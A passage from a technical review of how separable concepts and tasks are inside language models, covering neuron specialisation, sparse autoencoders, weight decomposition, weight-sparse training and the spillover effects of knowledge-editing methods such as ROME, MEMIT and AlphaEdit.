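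Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, compared a broad division of text with a narrower one in three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The broad division separated English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The narrower one separated four groups of school and university subjects: quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. Within each division, they measured each neuron's average activation on the four kinds of text and calculated each kind's share of the total. A neuron equally active on all four would have a 25% share for each.

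For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of a model's neurons had a share above 60% for one kind of text, but for academic subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models did.

Armstrong and colleagues then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for each kind of text, and subtracted the damage done by zeroing random neurons. For languages, the remaining damage was almost entirely confined to the language whose neurons were zeroed. In Mistral 7B, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the prediction error on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, which divides the typical probability of the right token by about 5,000. The error on English text rose by 0.013 nats, which lowers that probability by about 1%.

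Subjects were much less separable. Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 12 to 18 points on that subject's questions and 3 to 8 points on other subjects' questions. Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern flat, which seems too strong for averages that differ this much. They also report that the drop on a subject's own questions was never more than 2.4 times the drop on the others, which doesn't fit these averages, so the size of the difference is unclear.

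The sets of neurons for different languages barely overlapped (below 0.003), but this is weak evidence of modularity. A neuron can't have a very high share for two kinds of text, so selecting neurons by their share nearly guarantees separate sets. The sets for most pairs of subjects overlapped just as little, although the effects of removing them were much less specific.

Even the code neurons were also used for maths. Removing them lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems written in English by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. Removing the English neurons had effects ranging from a 1-point gain to a 13-point loss. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that maths and code tasks share neurons. It also shows the risk of naming a set of neurons after the text used to find it. A developer who removed "code neurons" after checking only English, Spanish and Chinese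 text would have missed the damage to maths.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that separate neurons form only where the training data is divided by vocabulary and script. Chinese and English text contain mostly different tokens, while biology and physics questions share most of theirs. This plausibly explains why languages separate so well, but Armstrong and colleagues didn't vary the training data to test it. The word "only" also conflicts with Han and colleagues' results, in which physical and social reasoning depend on largely different neurons even though most of the problems are in ordinary English.

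The two studies may conflict because they selected neurons differently. Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were while the model read a question, and Han and colleagues selected them by how much they affected the answer. A neuron could be equally active on biology and physics questions but affect the answer only in biology, and a search based on activation would miss it. The studies also compared different kinds of tasks. Biology and history questions require different facts but often the same operation, recalling a fact and choosing a letter. Predicting whether a chain will sink and inferring that someone feels ashamed may require different operations as well as different facts.

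There is good evidence that some neurons specialise in languages and kinds of reasoning, but much weaker evidence that any specialise in subjects. Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons dedicated to a question's subject, though a simple linear classifier could identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. Subjects are also much broader than concepts, and none of these experiments compared two neighbouring ideas, such as two viruses, while holding the question format and the operation constant.

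## Do learned features or weight components separate better than neurons?

Li and Subramani found much more separation with neurons than with components, so how much sharing an experiment finds depends partly on the units it uses. Neurons may not be the best units either, since a network can spread one feature over many of them. Some researchers learn new units from a network's activations. Others split its weights into simple pieces, or train networks with so few connections that the ordinary units become easier to tell apart.

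Describing a network in terms of learned features or weight components instead of neurons doesn't change what it computes, but it gives developers new ways to intervene. One of these might remove a concept that can't be removed cleanly by intervening on any set of neurons.

### Learning features from activations

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions:

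f = g(E(x − b) + c)

x′ = Df + b

The encoder E produces one number for each learned feature, and the function g sets most of these numbers to zero. Each column of the decoder D is the direction of one feature, so x′ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus an offset b. In the basic version, training minimises:

|x − x′|² + λ Σ f(i)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values. The autoencoders that Arora and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B have eight times as many features as x has dimensions. At each position in the residual stream, they turn 4,096 numbers into 32,768, most of which are zero.

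A transcoder is similar in form to an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. It therefore approximates the block's computation, whereas an autoencoder only represents the result of a computation. The multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a cross-layer transcoder, in which one unit can contribute to the outputs of several MLP blocks.

Neither method reproduces the network exactly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which replacing the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder made the model's predictions as poor as those of a GPT-4 trained with about 10% of the compute. A concept that seems to have its own feature may therefore also be present in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and turning off the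 feature would not remove it from there.

### One concept, several features

Researchers choose the number of features before training, and this choice affects which features appear. An autoencoder or transcoder with a larger dictionary can replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 units on the same small language model, and the number of units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have a separate unit for every training example.

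Feature splitting can change the measured overlap between two circuits even when the network stays the same. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for closing a bracket, and the circuits for Python and LaTeX both use it. A larger dictionary might have one feature for closing brackets in Python and another for LaTeX. The overlap on this step would then fall from 1 to 0. The two narrow features may still have similar directions, so suppressing one could also weaken the other.

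Absorption makes a feature's label misleading. Suppose a network represents "mammal" and "dog" with perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a dog activates both with strength 1. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. It could instead learn a "dog" feature that points halfway between the two directions. This feature reconstructs the same vector with a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The "mammal" feature then fires for whales and cats but not for dogs.

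Turning off "mammal" would now have no effect on texts about dogs, and turning off "dog" would remove the information that a dog is a mammal. Someone who knew only the labels would probably predict the opposite. So even a feature that fires only on one concept may carry other concepts too, and that concept may also be represented elsewhere.

### Steering a single feature

Experimenters steer a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, or suppress it by subtracting one. Any later layer that reads along a direction that overlaps with it also receives some of the change. For example, if a feature is added at ten times its normal strength, a layer that reads along a direction with a cosine of 0.05 to it receives half the signal that a feature aligned with that direction would produce at normal strength. Strong steering can therefore disturb concepts whose directions are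 almost perpendicular to the target's.

Anthropic researchers measured such side effects in 2024 by steering features in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed related to social bias. Moderate steering had little effect on the model's general abilities, but strong steering reduced them. Some features also had effects that their labels didn't suggest. For example, features that seemed to concern gender bias also changed the model's answers on tests of age bias, an effect that testing only gender bias and general ability would have missed.

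The result shows that a feature with a clear label can be a poor guide to what an intervention will change. It doesn't show whether the model's representations of the two biases overlap or the autoencoder failed to separate them. In Li and Subramani's later comparison in Gemma 2 2B, features also had no advantage, since removing feature circuits was about as specific to the task as removing neuron circuits.

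### The case for plain neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers stopped using neurons too early. Earlier comparisons found that circuits of autoencoder features were much smaller than circuits of neurons, but they used the MLP block's output, where the neurons have already been mixed together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, circuits for subject–verb agreement became about 100 times smaller, and most of the learned features' advantage disappeared. The rest disappeared when they replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching, which needs one backward pass through the model instead of the ten they had used for integrated gradients.

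They also looked at how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit had 257 neurons with high attribution scores. They picked 23 with informative labels and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. Multiplying each group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except the one labelled "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

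One neuron had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. Rescaling it let Arora and colleagues change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them, for example from Austin to Texas. This is strong evidence that a single neuron can have a large effect on one step of a task.

But a neuron can matter for a concept without being specific to it. One neuron in the group for saying "Austin" has the label "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. Suppressing them to remove Austin or Dallas would probably affect other words and cities. Arora and colleagues' results are a good reason to include neurons in any comparison, but they compared the size of circuits, which doesn't show whether different tasks or concepts use different neurons.

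### Splitting the weights

Features describe what a network represents, but a developer who wants to remove a capability permanently has to change the weights. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder that they train to be unimportant:

W ≈ u(1)v(1)ᵀ + u(2)v(2)ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. Given an activation vector x, piece i adds u(i) to the output in proportion to how far x points along v(i). There can be more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate computations that share the same neurons.

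Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method favors those whose pieces the model needs only occasionally. A separate network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0, removing all or part of the piece should not change the model's prediction.

Removing all the unimportant pieces at once is too weak a test, because their effects can cancel out. If one piece raises the right answer's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant even though removing either one alone would change the score. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the model's output to stay roughly the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is removed. They can't try every combination, so during training they use an adversarial search to find the ones that do the most damage.

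This requirement also discourages splitting one general mechanism into many narrow pieces. If the method did this and marked only one piece as important for each text, the adversary could leave the others switched on and spoil the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed their method eight times as many pieces, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It divided 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. The decomposition held up fairly well against a weak adversary. After the adversary searched for harmful combinations for 20 steps, the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. The researchers argue that complete robustness would be the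 wrong goal, because an adversary can exploit random interference between unused pieces, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

### How much do two similar sentences share?

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown" and "his" in "The prince lost his crown". The first circuit contained 150 pieces and the second 160, counting a piece separately at each word position. They shared 95, a Jaccard overlap of 0.44. The pieces that carry the information that the princess is female appeared only in the first circuit, while pieces that respond to "lost" and predict a pronoun appeared in both.

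This reuse is expected, but the two sentences are almost identical, so much lower overlap between two different tasks would not by itself show that the tasks are separate.

The size of these circuits also depended on the test. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed all the other pieces at once, six were enough to predict "her". But when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to leave in, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce the answer, but other parts of the model can override it. A circuit that looks small and self-contained under ordinary ablation may therefore depend on much more of the network.

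### Computations spread over attention heads

A computation can span several attention heads, though circuit studies usually treat each head as one unit. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and the resulting attention scores determine how much it draws on each one. Bushnaq and colleagues split the matrices that produce the queries and keys into components, so they could write each attention score as a sum of contributions from pairs of components, one from each matrix.

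One of the six heads in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single pair of query and key pieces produced much of this behaviour and also directed other heads towards recent tokens. Removing the pair's query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces had very little effect. No query or key piece in the layer was confined to one head.

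If this is common in larger models, describing circuits as sets of heads can hide sharing, because two tasks may use the same computation but depend most on different heads. This might help explain why Merullo and colleagues found no overlap between the ten strongest heads for the name task and the ten strongest for the colour task in GPT-2 XL, although nobody has tested that explanation.

### An edit by hand

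If each piece has one job, we should be able to edit a model by changing a single piece. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make a model continue every emoticon with "o", as in the surprised face ":o", without changing how it treats colons elsewhere. They found six pieces in one MLP matrix that respond specifically to the first character of an emoticon, chose one, and replaced its write direction with a direction that makes "o" more likely.

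The edit worked, and its side effects on the model's predictions were measured both for the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and throughout ordinary text. It was compared with LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to a weight matrix. LoRA was applied to the same matrix and trained to produce "o" and otherwise leave the predictions unchanged. With ten training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but larger ones in ordinary text. With 947 examples, it had smaller side effects in both.

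Understanding one piece helped most when there was little training data. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose emoticons because the model had a few pieces that seemed to handle nothing else, which makes this a favourable case. The experiment shows that some behaviours are localised enough to edit by hand, but not how many.

### Are edits to weight pieces more local?

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested more edits and used larger models. It also proposes a decomposition that learns activation features and weight pieces together, so that each piece is switched on by one feature. It treats a transcoder as another way of splitting weights, because each transcoder unit also reads one direction and writes another.

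They took one weight matrix from each of three models and split it into pieces with each method. To measure the effects of an edit, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output. They picked a target feature of this autoencoder, removed between one and 50 of the pieces that affected it most, and ran the model on a million tokens. Their localization score is the change in the target feature divided by the change in all other features. The table shows this score divided by the score after removing the same number of random pieces.

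| Units removed | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces learned together with features | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder units | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Adversarially tested pieces | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The adversarially tested pieces come from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, and choosing them carefully was no better than choosing them at random. In Qwen3 8B, a language model acting as judge could barely tell what they had in common, scoring 0.22 on a test where guessing scores 0.20. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the method to replace one matrix in a trained model, but the result was too inaccurate to include in their comparison of circuits.

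Both results come from researchers with a competing method, who decomposed single matrices rather than a whole model. But the results suggest that the method that worked on a four-layer model will need changes to work on larger ones.

The absolute scores are low for every method. The best score in Qwen3 8B was 0.053, which means the target feature changed only about 5% as much as the others did. Transcoder units scored almost the same, 0.050. The gap between 6.7 and 2.5 in the table seems to come mainly from how badly random edits did with each method. A developer would care more about the absolute score, and by that measure neither kind of edit was very local.

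The measurement could make edits look worse than they are because it counts side effects in the features of a sparse autoencoder, which can split one concept across several features. If the autoencoder has divided a concept into five features, an edit that removes the concept perfectly will change all five, and four of those changes will count as side effects.

### Training with few connections

The methods so far try to separate concepts in a network after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to keep them from mixing during training. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes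 the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. Circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall quality of prediction. The circuit for quotation marks needed only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another indicates whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

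Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion on its other arithmetic units. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, so the method is unlikely to produce a leading model.

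Yan and colleagues get sparse connections by approximating each weight matrix of a trained model as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. The resulting rank-one pieces each connect to only a few inputs and outputs. The method needed less than 1% of the data that transcoders and other trained methods needed for the same accuracy, and it usually gave circuits with fewer connections. They tested it on models as large as Qwen3.5 27B, although they replaced only one matrix in that model.

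### Small circuits can still overlap

A smaller circuit is easier to understand, but it isn't necessarily more separate from other circuits. Suppose two tasks each use 160 connections and share 80 of them, an overlap of 0.33 (80 of 240 distinct connections). If the circuits and their shared part all shrink to a sixteenth of their size, each circuit has ten connections, five of them shared, and the overlap is still 0.33.

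Gao and colleagues did not measure how much their tasks' circuits overlap. They showed that removing a circuit severely harms its own task, but this doesn't show whether other tasks survive. Their detailed examples suggest that some sharing remains. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. The connections a circuit doesn't use presumably serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that concepts are often still spread over units that also do other tasks, though much less than in ordinary models.

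Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, measured sharing between circuits in a transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights after training, retrained it to recover accuracy, and compared the circuits for 100 classes of image. One measure of modularity, how cleanly the weights divide into groups, rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90% removed.

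The circuits did not become more separate after pruning. Before pruning, a circuit for one class contained 15.0% of the model's units on average, and 2.66% of the units belonged to nearly every class's circuit, about 14 times as many as expected by chance. After pruning, the circuits were slightly larger. Relative to the circuits, this common core was about the same size at 70% sparsity and about 11% larger at 90%. A network's weights can therefore form neat clusters even when its classes still share units.

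Training a network to be sparse may separate its functions better than pruning it after training. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks to compute five functions of two binary numbers, including a + b, ab and a². For some networks, they added a penalty on weight size that pushes many weights to zero. They measured how far each important weight's influence was concentrated on a single function. In the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first layer remained largely shared. A different penalty, which shrinks weights without making them exactly zero, produced much less specialisation.

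This is good evidence that training for sparsity can separate tasks, at least in a network with three hidden layers. But the network had a separate set of outputs for each function, which makes the last layer easier to divide by function. A language model uses the same output vocabulary for every task. Two subjects that share much of their language and knowledge may be more comparable to the network's early layers, where all the functions start from the same two numbers.

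## What else changes when one fact or behaviour is edited?

Most research on editing language models concerns single facts, such as which city the Louvre is in. Researchers change some weights so that the model gives a new answer, then check what else has changed. Looking for these unintended changes, called spillover, also tests modularity, because if two facts use separate weights, editing one should not affect the other.

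### An MLP block as a memory

In 2022, Dai and others used attribution to find individual "knowledge neurons" for a fact in BERT, an early language model, and rewrote the fact by changing the weights attached to them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead treated the second half of an MLP block as a single memory that many facts share. This half is a matrix W that turns the block's neuron activations k (the key) into its output v = Wk (the value stored under that key). When a model reads "The Space Needle is in", the activations at the end of "Needle" are the key, and the value carries information such as "Seattle" to later layers.

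Let the columns of K be the keys of all the facts in the memory, and the columns of V their values. The matrix that fits them with the smallest squared error satisfies WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), looks for a new matrix Ŵ that fits the old facts as well as possible but maps the edited fact's key kₑ exactly to a new value vₑ. Adding this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives:

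ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkₑᵀ

Subtracting the first equation and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the edit:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ

Because Ŵkₑ has to equal vₑ, Λ must be (vₑ − Wkₑ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ). The numerator is the correction, the difference between the new value and what the layer produced before. Applying the edited matrix to the key k of some other fact shows how far that fact's output moves:

Ŵk − Wk = (vₑ − Wkₑ) × (kₑᵀC⁻¹k) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

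So every other fact receives the same correction, multiplied by a number that depends on how much its key overlaps with the edited fact's key. If C is the identity matrix and the two keys have the same length, this number is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose we edit the model to place the Louvre in Rome, and the key for the Eiffel Tower has a cosine of 0.3 with the key for the Louvre. The layer's output for the Eiffel Tower then shifts by 30% of the correction. Whether the model now places the tower in Rome depends on how strongly it favoured Paris before the edit.

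In practice C is not the identity, which reduces the edit's effect on other facts. Take the keys (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the first number reflects something that nearly all keys have in common. Their cosine is 0.9, so if C were the identity, the second fact would receive 90% of the correction. If C instead has 90, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, because the first direction is so common, the share falls to 0.1/1.1, or 9%. ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text, so the edit relies less on directions that many other facts use.

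Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to insert false facts into GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The edits made the new answer more likely than the old one for essentially every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. The knowledge-neuron method, which Dai and others had designed for a different kind of model, did so for 28.7% of paraphrases, barely more than the 22.2% in the unedited model. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the right answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time after a ROME edit, compared with 78.1% before.

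### How many edits add up

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the formula to a series of edits. Write p(i, j) for the overlap ratio between edited fact i and some other fact j, and δ(i) for the correction made in edit i. After n edits, the output for fact j has moved by:

p(1, j)δ(1) + p(2, j)δ(2) + … + p(n, j)δ(n)

The same sum applies to facts the editor has already changed, but it includes only later edits, so the earliest edits are disturbed the most. The sum is guaranteed to be zero only if all the keys are perpendicular after accounting for C, which they are not when their directions overlap.

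How fast the damage grows depends on whether the shifts cancel. The table gives the total shift as a multiple of one correction, assuming every overlap is 0.01 in size and all corrections are equally large.

| Number of edits | Shifts in random directions | Shifts all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

Hu and colleagues say that interference grows linearly, as in the last column. But they also found that the overlaps average about zero, so much of the interference should cancel at first. The corrections may also grow, because each one is measured from the weights left by the previous edits. A damaged layer may need larger corrections, which do more damage.

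Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps among 128 facts in eleven models. Most were close to zero, especially in larger models, but a few were very high. In the first layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00, so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same to the other. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model links related facts. A simpler explanation is that the two names end in the same letters, and little information from the rest of the name has reached the last token by the first layer. This would also explain their other example, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". ROME edits middle layers, where such pairs should be easier to tell apart.

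### Consequences that should follow

Some spillover is desirable. If Lionel Messi has moved to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of several thousand edits, each with questions about facts that should change and facts that should not. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions where the model had known the facts needed for the answer. These are ROME's results on GPT-2 XL for four of the six kinds of question, using an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling as the example:

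| Question | Should the edit affect it? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the new sibling's sibling? | Yes | 26.5% |
| What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes | 37.9% |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes | 37.7% |
| Who is Prince's mother? | No | 37.6% |

Across models, ROME and two other methods that edit weights averaged between 38% and 66% over all six kinds. They did well when the question only used another name for the same person.

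ROME's formula explains much of this. The new sibling has a different key from Prince, so the edit barely affects questions about that person. Any effect on another key is a fraction of the same correction, which points towards the new answer rather than its logical consequences. The edit affects questions about Prince's mother too much, because ROME takes its key from the subject's name. Every fact about Prince therefore has nearly the same key and receives nearly the whole correction. ROME is designed to limit this by choosing a new value that leaves the model's continuations of "Prince is a" unchanged, but preserving those continuations doesn't protect every other fact about him.

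The models could often work out the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question. This method scored more than 10 points higher than ROME in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and 29 points higher in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. So the low scores don't show that these models can't reason from a changed fact. ROME changes what the model retrieves for one key, which is a narrower change than making it answer consistently with the new fact.

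The benchmark and its models are old, but newer editors have the same weakness. *SUIT* (2025) tested several on 100 edits about popular subjects. With the best editor, which was the paper's own method, the edited models correctly answered about a quarter of the questions about logical consequences.

### Changes that should not follow

An edit can look precise because the test is too easy. After an edit that places the Louvre in Rome, the standard test covers other sights in Paris without mentioning the Louvre. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) made the test harder by putting the edited fact at the start of each question. For example, after an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the prompt stated this false fact and then asked for Montesquieu's native language. The table shows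 how often GPT-J still rated the right answer as more likely than the edited one.

| Method | Standard questions | Edited fact mentioned first |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT, a successor to ROME | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also does worse on the harder questions, because models tend to repeat what they have just read. That accounts for 20 points of the drop. The model edited with ROME still scores 30 points below the unedited model on these questions, compared with 4 points below on the standard ones. In a smaller model edited to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make it say that Obama was born in Rome. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call these "loud facts". Once the edited value is in the text, it seems to override information about other subjects.

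### Damage from many edits

MEMIT finds one update that fits a whole batch of new facts and spreads it over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports that GPT-J recalled 96.7% of 10,000 facts inserted this way, but only 21.0% when ROME inserted them one after another. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6% after MEMIT and fell to 0.9% after ROME. This fits the sum above, since a method that fits all the new facts together can stop them from interfering with each other.

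MEMIT has the same problem when edits are made one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two phases, in which the model slowly loses unrelated facts and abilities and then suddenly collapses. With MEMIT, the collapse began after about 1,400 edits, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases well before that.

ROME's collapse came partly from its code, which did not compute the key in the same way throughout the formula. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that with corrected versions, models kept their performance on other tasks over thousands of edits. But corrected ROME still failed under more realistic conditions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues used a corrected version to make 1,000 edits in a row in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Afterwards, the models gave the new answer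 at most 0.1% of the time and scored at most 2.8% on unrelated questions.

Yang and colleagues also showed that even single edits work less well than the published figures suggest. On questions that a Llama 2 model had got wrong, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier tests. Two of the six methods pulled the average down, and ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time. The earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it replied, and cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer. In Llama 3 8B, letting the reply continue until the model stopped on its own was enough alone to lower ROME's success from 95% to 48%. For example, one edited model correctly said that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, but then added "on April 2nd".

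### Protecting the other facts

If an edit disturbs other facts because their keys overlap, the editor could remove the overlap first. AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) does this with a projection P that removes from any vector the part along the keys of protected facts. If K₀ contains those keys, then PK₀ = 0, so an update of the form ΔP changes nothing for them.

For the pair of keys with a cosine of 0.3, removing the part of the Louvre's key that lies along the Eiffel Tower's leaves 91% of its squared length. An update that responds only to this remainder doesn't affect the Eiffel Tower, but it has to be about 5% larger to produce the full correction. At a cosine of 0.95, less than 10% of the squared length remains, and the update has to be 3.2 times as large, so it will probably disturb unprotected facts more. If two facts have the same key, no such update can change one without the other.

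When many facts are protected, any edit may disturb some of them, because real keys usually extend in every direction (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026, *BetaEdit*). AlphaEdit gets around this by treating directions that the protected keys hardly use as if they were unused, so each edit slightly disturbs the protected facts. Over 2,000 edits in Llama 3 8B, this disturbance kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's, although MEMIT does not guarantee that protected facts stay unchanged. Liu, Liu and Li's method restores a penalty for disturbing protected facts and also protects earlier edits. They report that it still works after 10,000 edits.

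Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and found that edits took hold at nearly the same rate. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer in 99% of cases. But its score on closely related facts fell from 89% to 69%, so the guarantee does not cover related facts missing from the sample of protected keys. The edited models also often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

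AlphaEdit did not work on every model. On Gemma 2 2B, the new answer won in only 45% of cases. Gemma rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, while AlphaEdit assumes the output is added unchanged. The method also failed on Phi-3, but that result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit because Phi-3 could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones in this test before the edits.

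After 5,000 edits, the new answer won in 48% to 49% of cases in all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested, about what chance would give. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 98% and Llama 3 8B at 69%, while the other two had not recovered. It is hard to see how 5,000 more edits could repair a damaged model, and Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge that the recovery may be an evaluation error, so the exact breaking point is doubtful. The evidence of gradual damage is better. Llama 3 8B's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to identify requests it should refuse declined sharply after about 5,000.

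Protecting other facts also doesn't produce the logical consequences that should follow from an edit. In the comparison from *SUIT*, AlphaEdit scored 0.60 on keeping a subject's other facts and MEMIT scored 0.22, but their scores on logical consequences were almost equal, at 0.21 and 0.19.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layers to edit. They added random noise to the subject's name in a factual prompt, then restored parts of GPT-2 XL's original activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP blocks at the last token of the name raised that probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, and restoring attention there raised it by up to 1.6. The effect was strongest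 in the middle layers, where ROME's edits also carried over best to paraphrases.

That agreement holds for averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether it holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each at several layers, and compared the strength of the trace at each layer with the success of the edit there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. With other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance.

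One possible reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, because they got similar results when they scored the edits on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. The derivation of ROME also suggests this, because the edit forces a layer to output vₑ for the key kₑ even if that layer previously contributed nothing to the fact. An edit may therefore work in a different layer from the one where tracing finds the information.

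This also weakens a common argument for localization, that a part stores a behaviour if editing that part changes the behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at any chosen location. In one of their examples, the best edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit therefore shows that a location can control a behaviour, but not that the model used it for that behaviour before. Localization may still help limit side effects, since Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether edits succeeded, and their test of neighbouring facts covers only a small part of what an edit can damage.

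### Narrow training with broad effects

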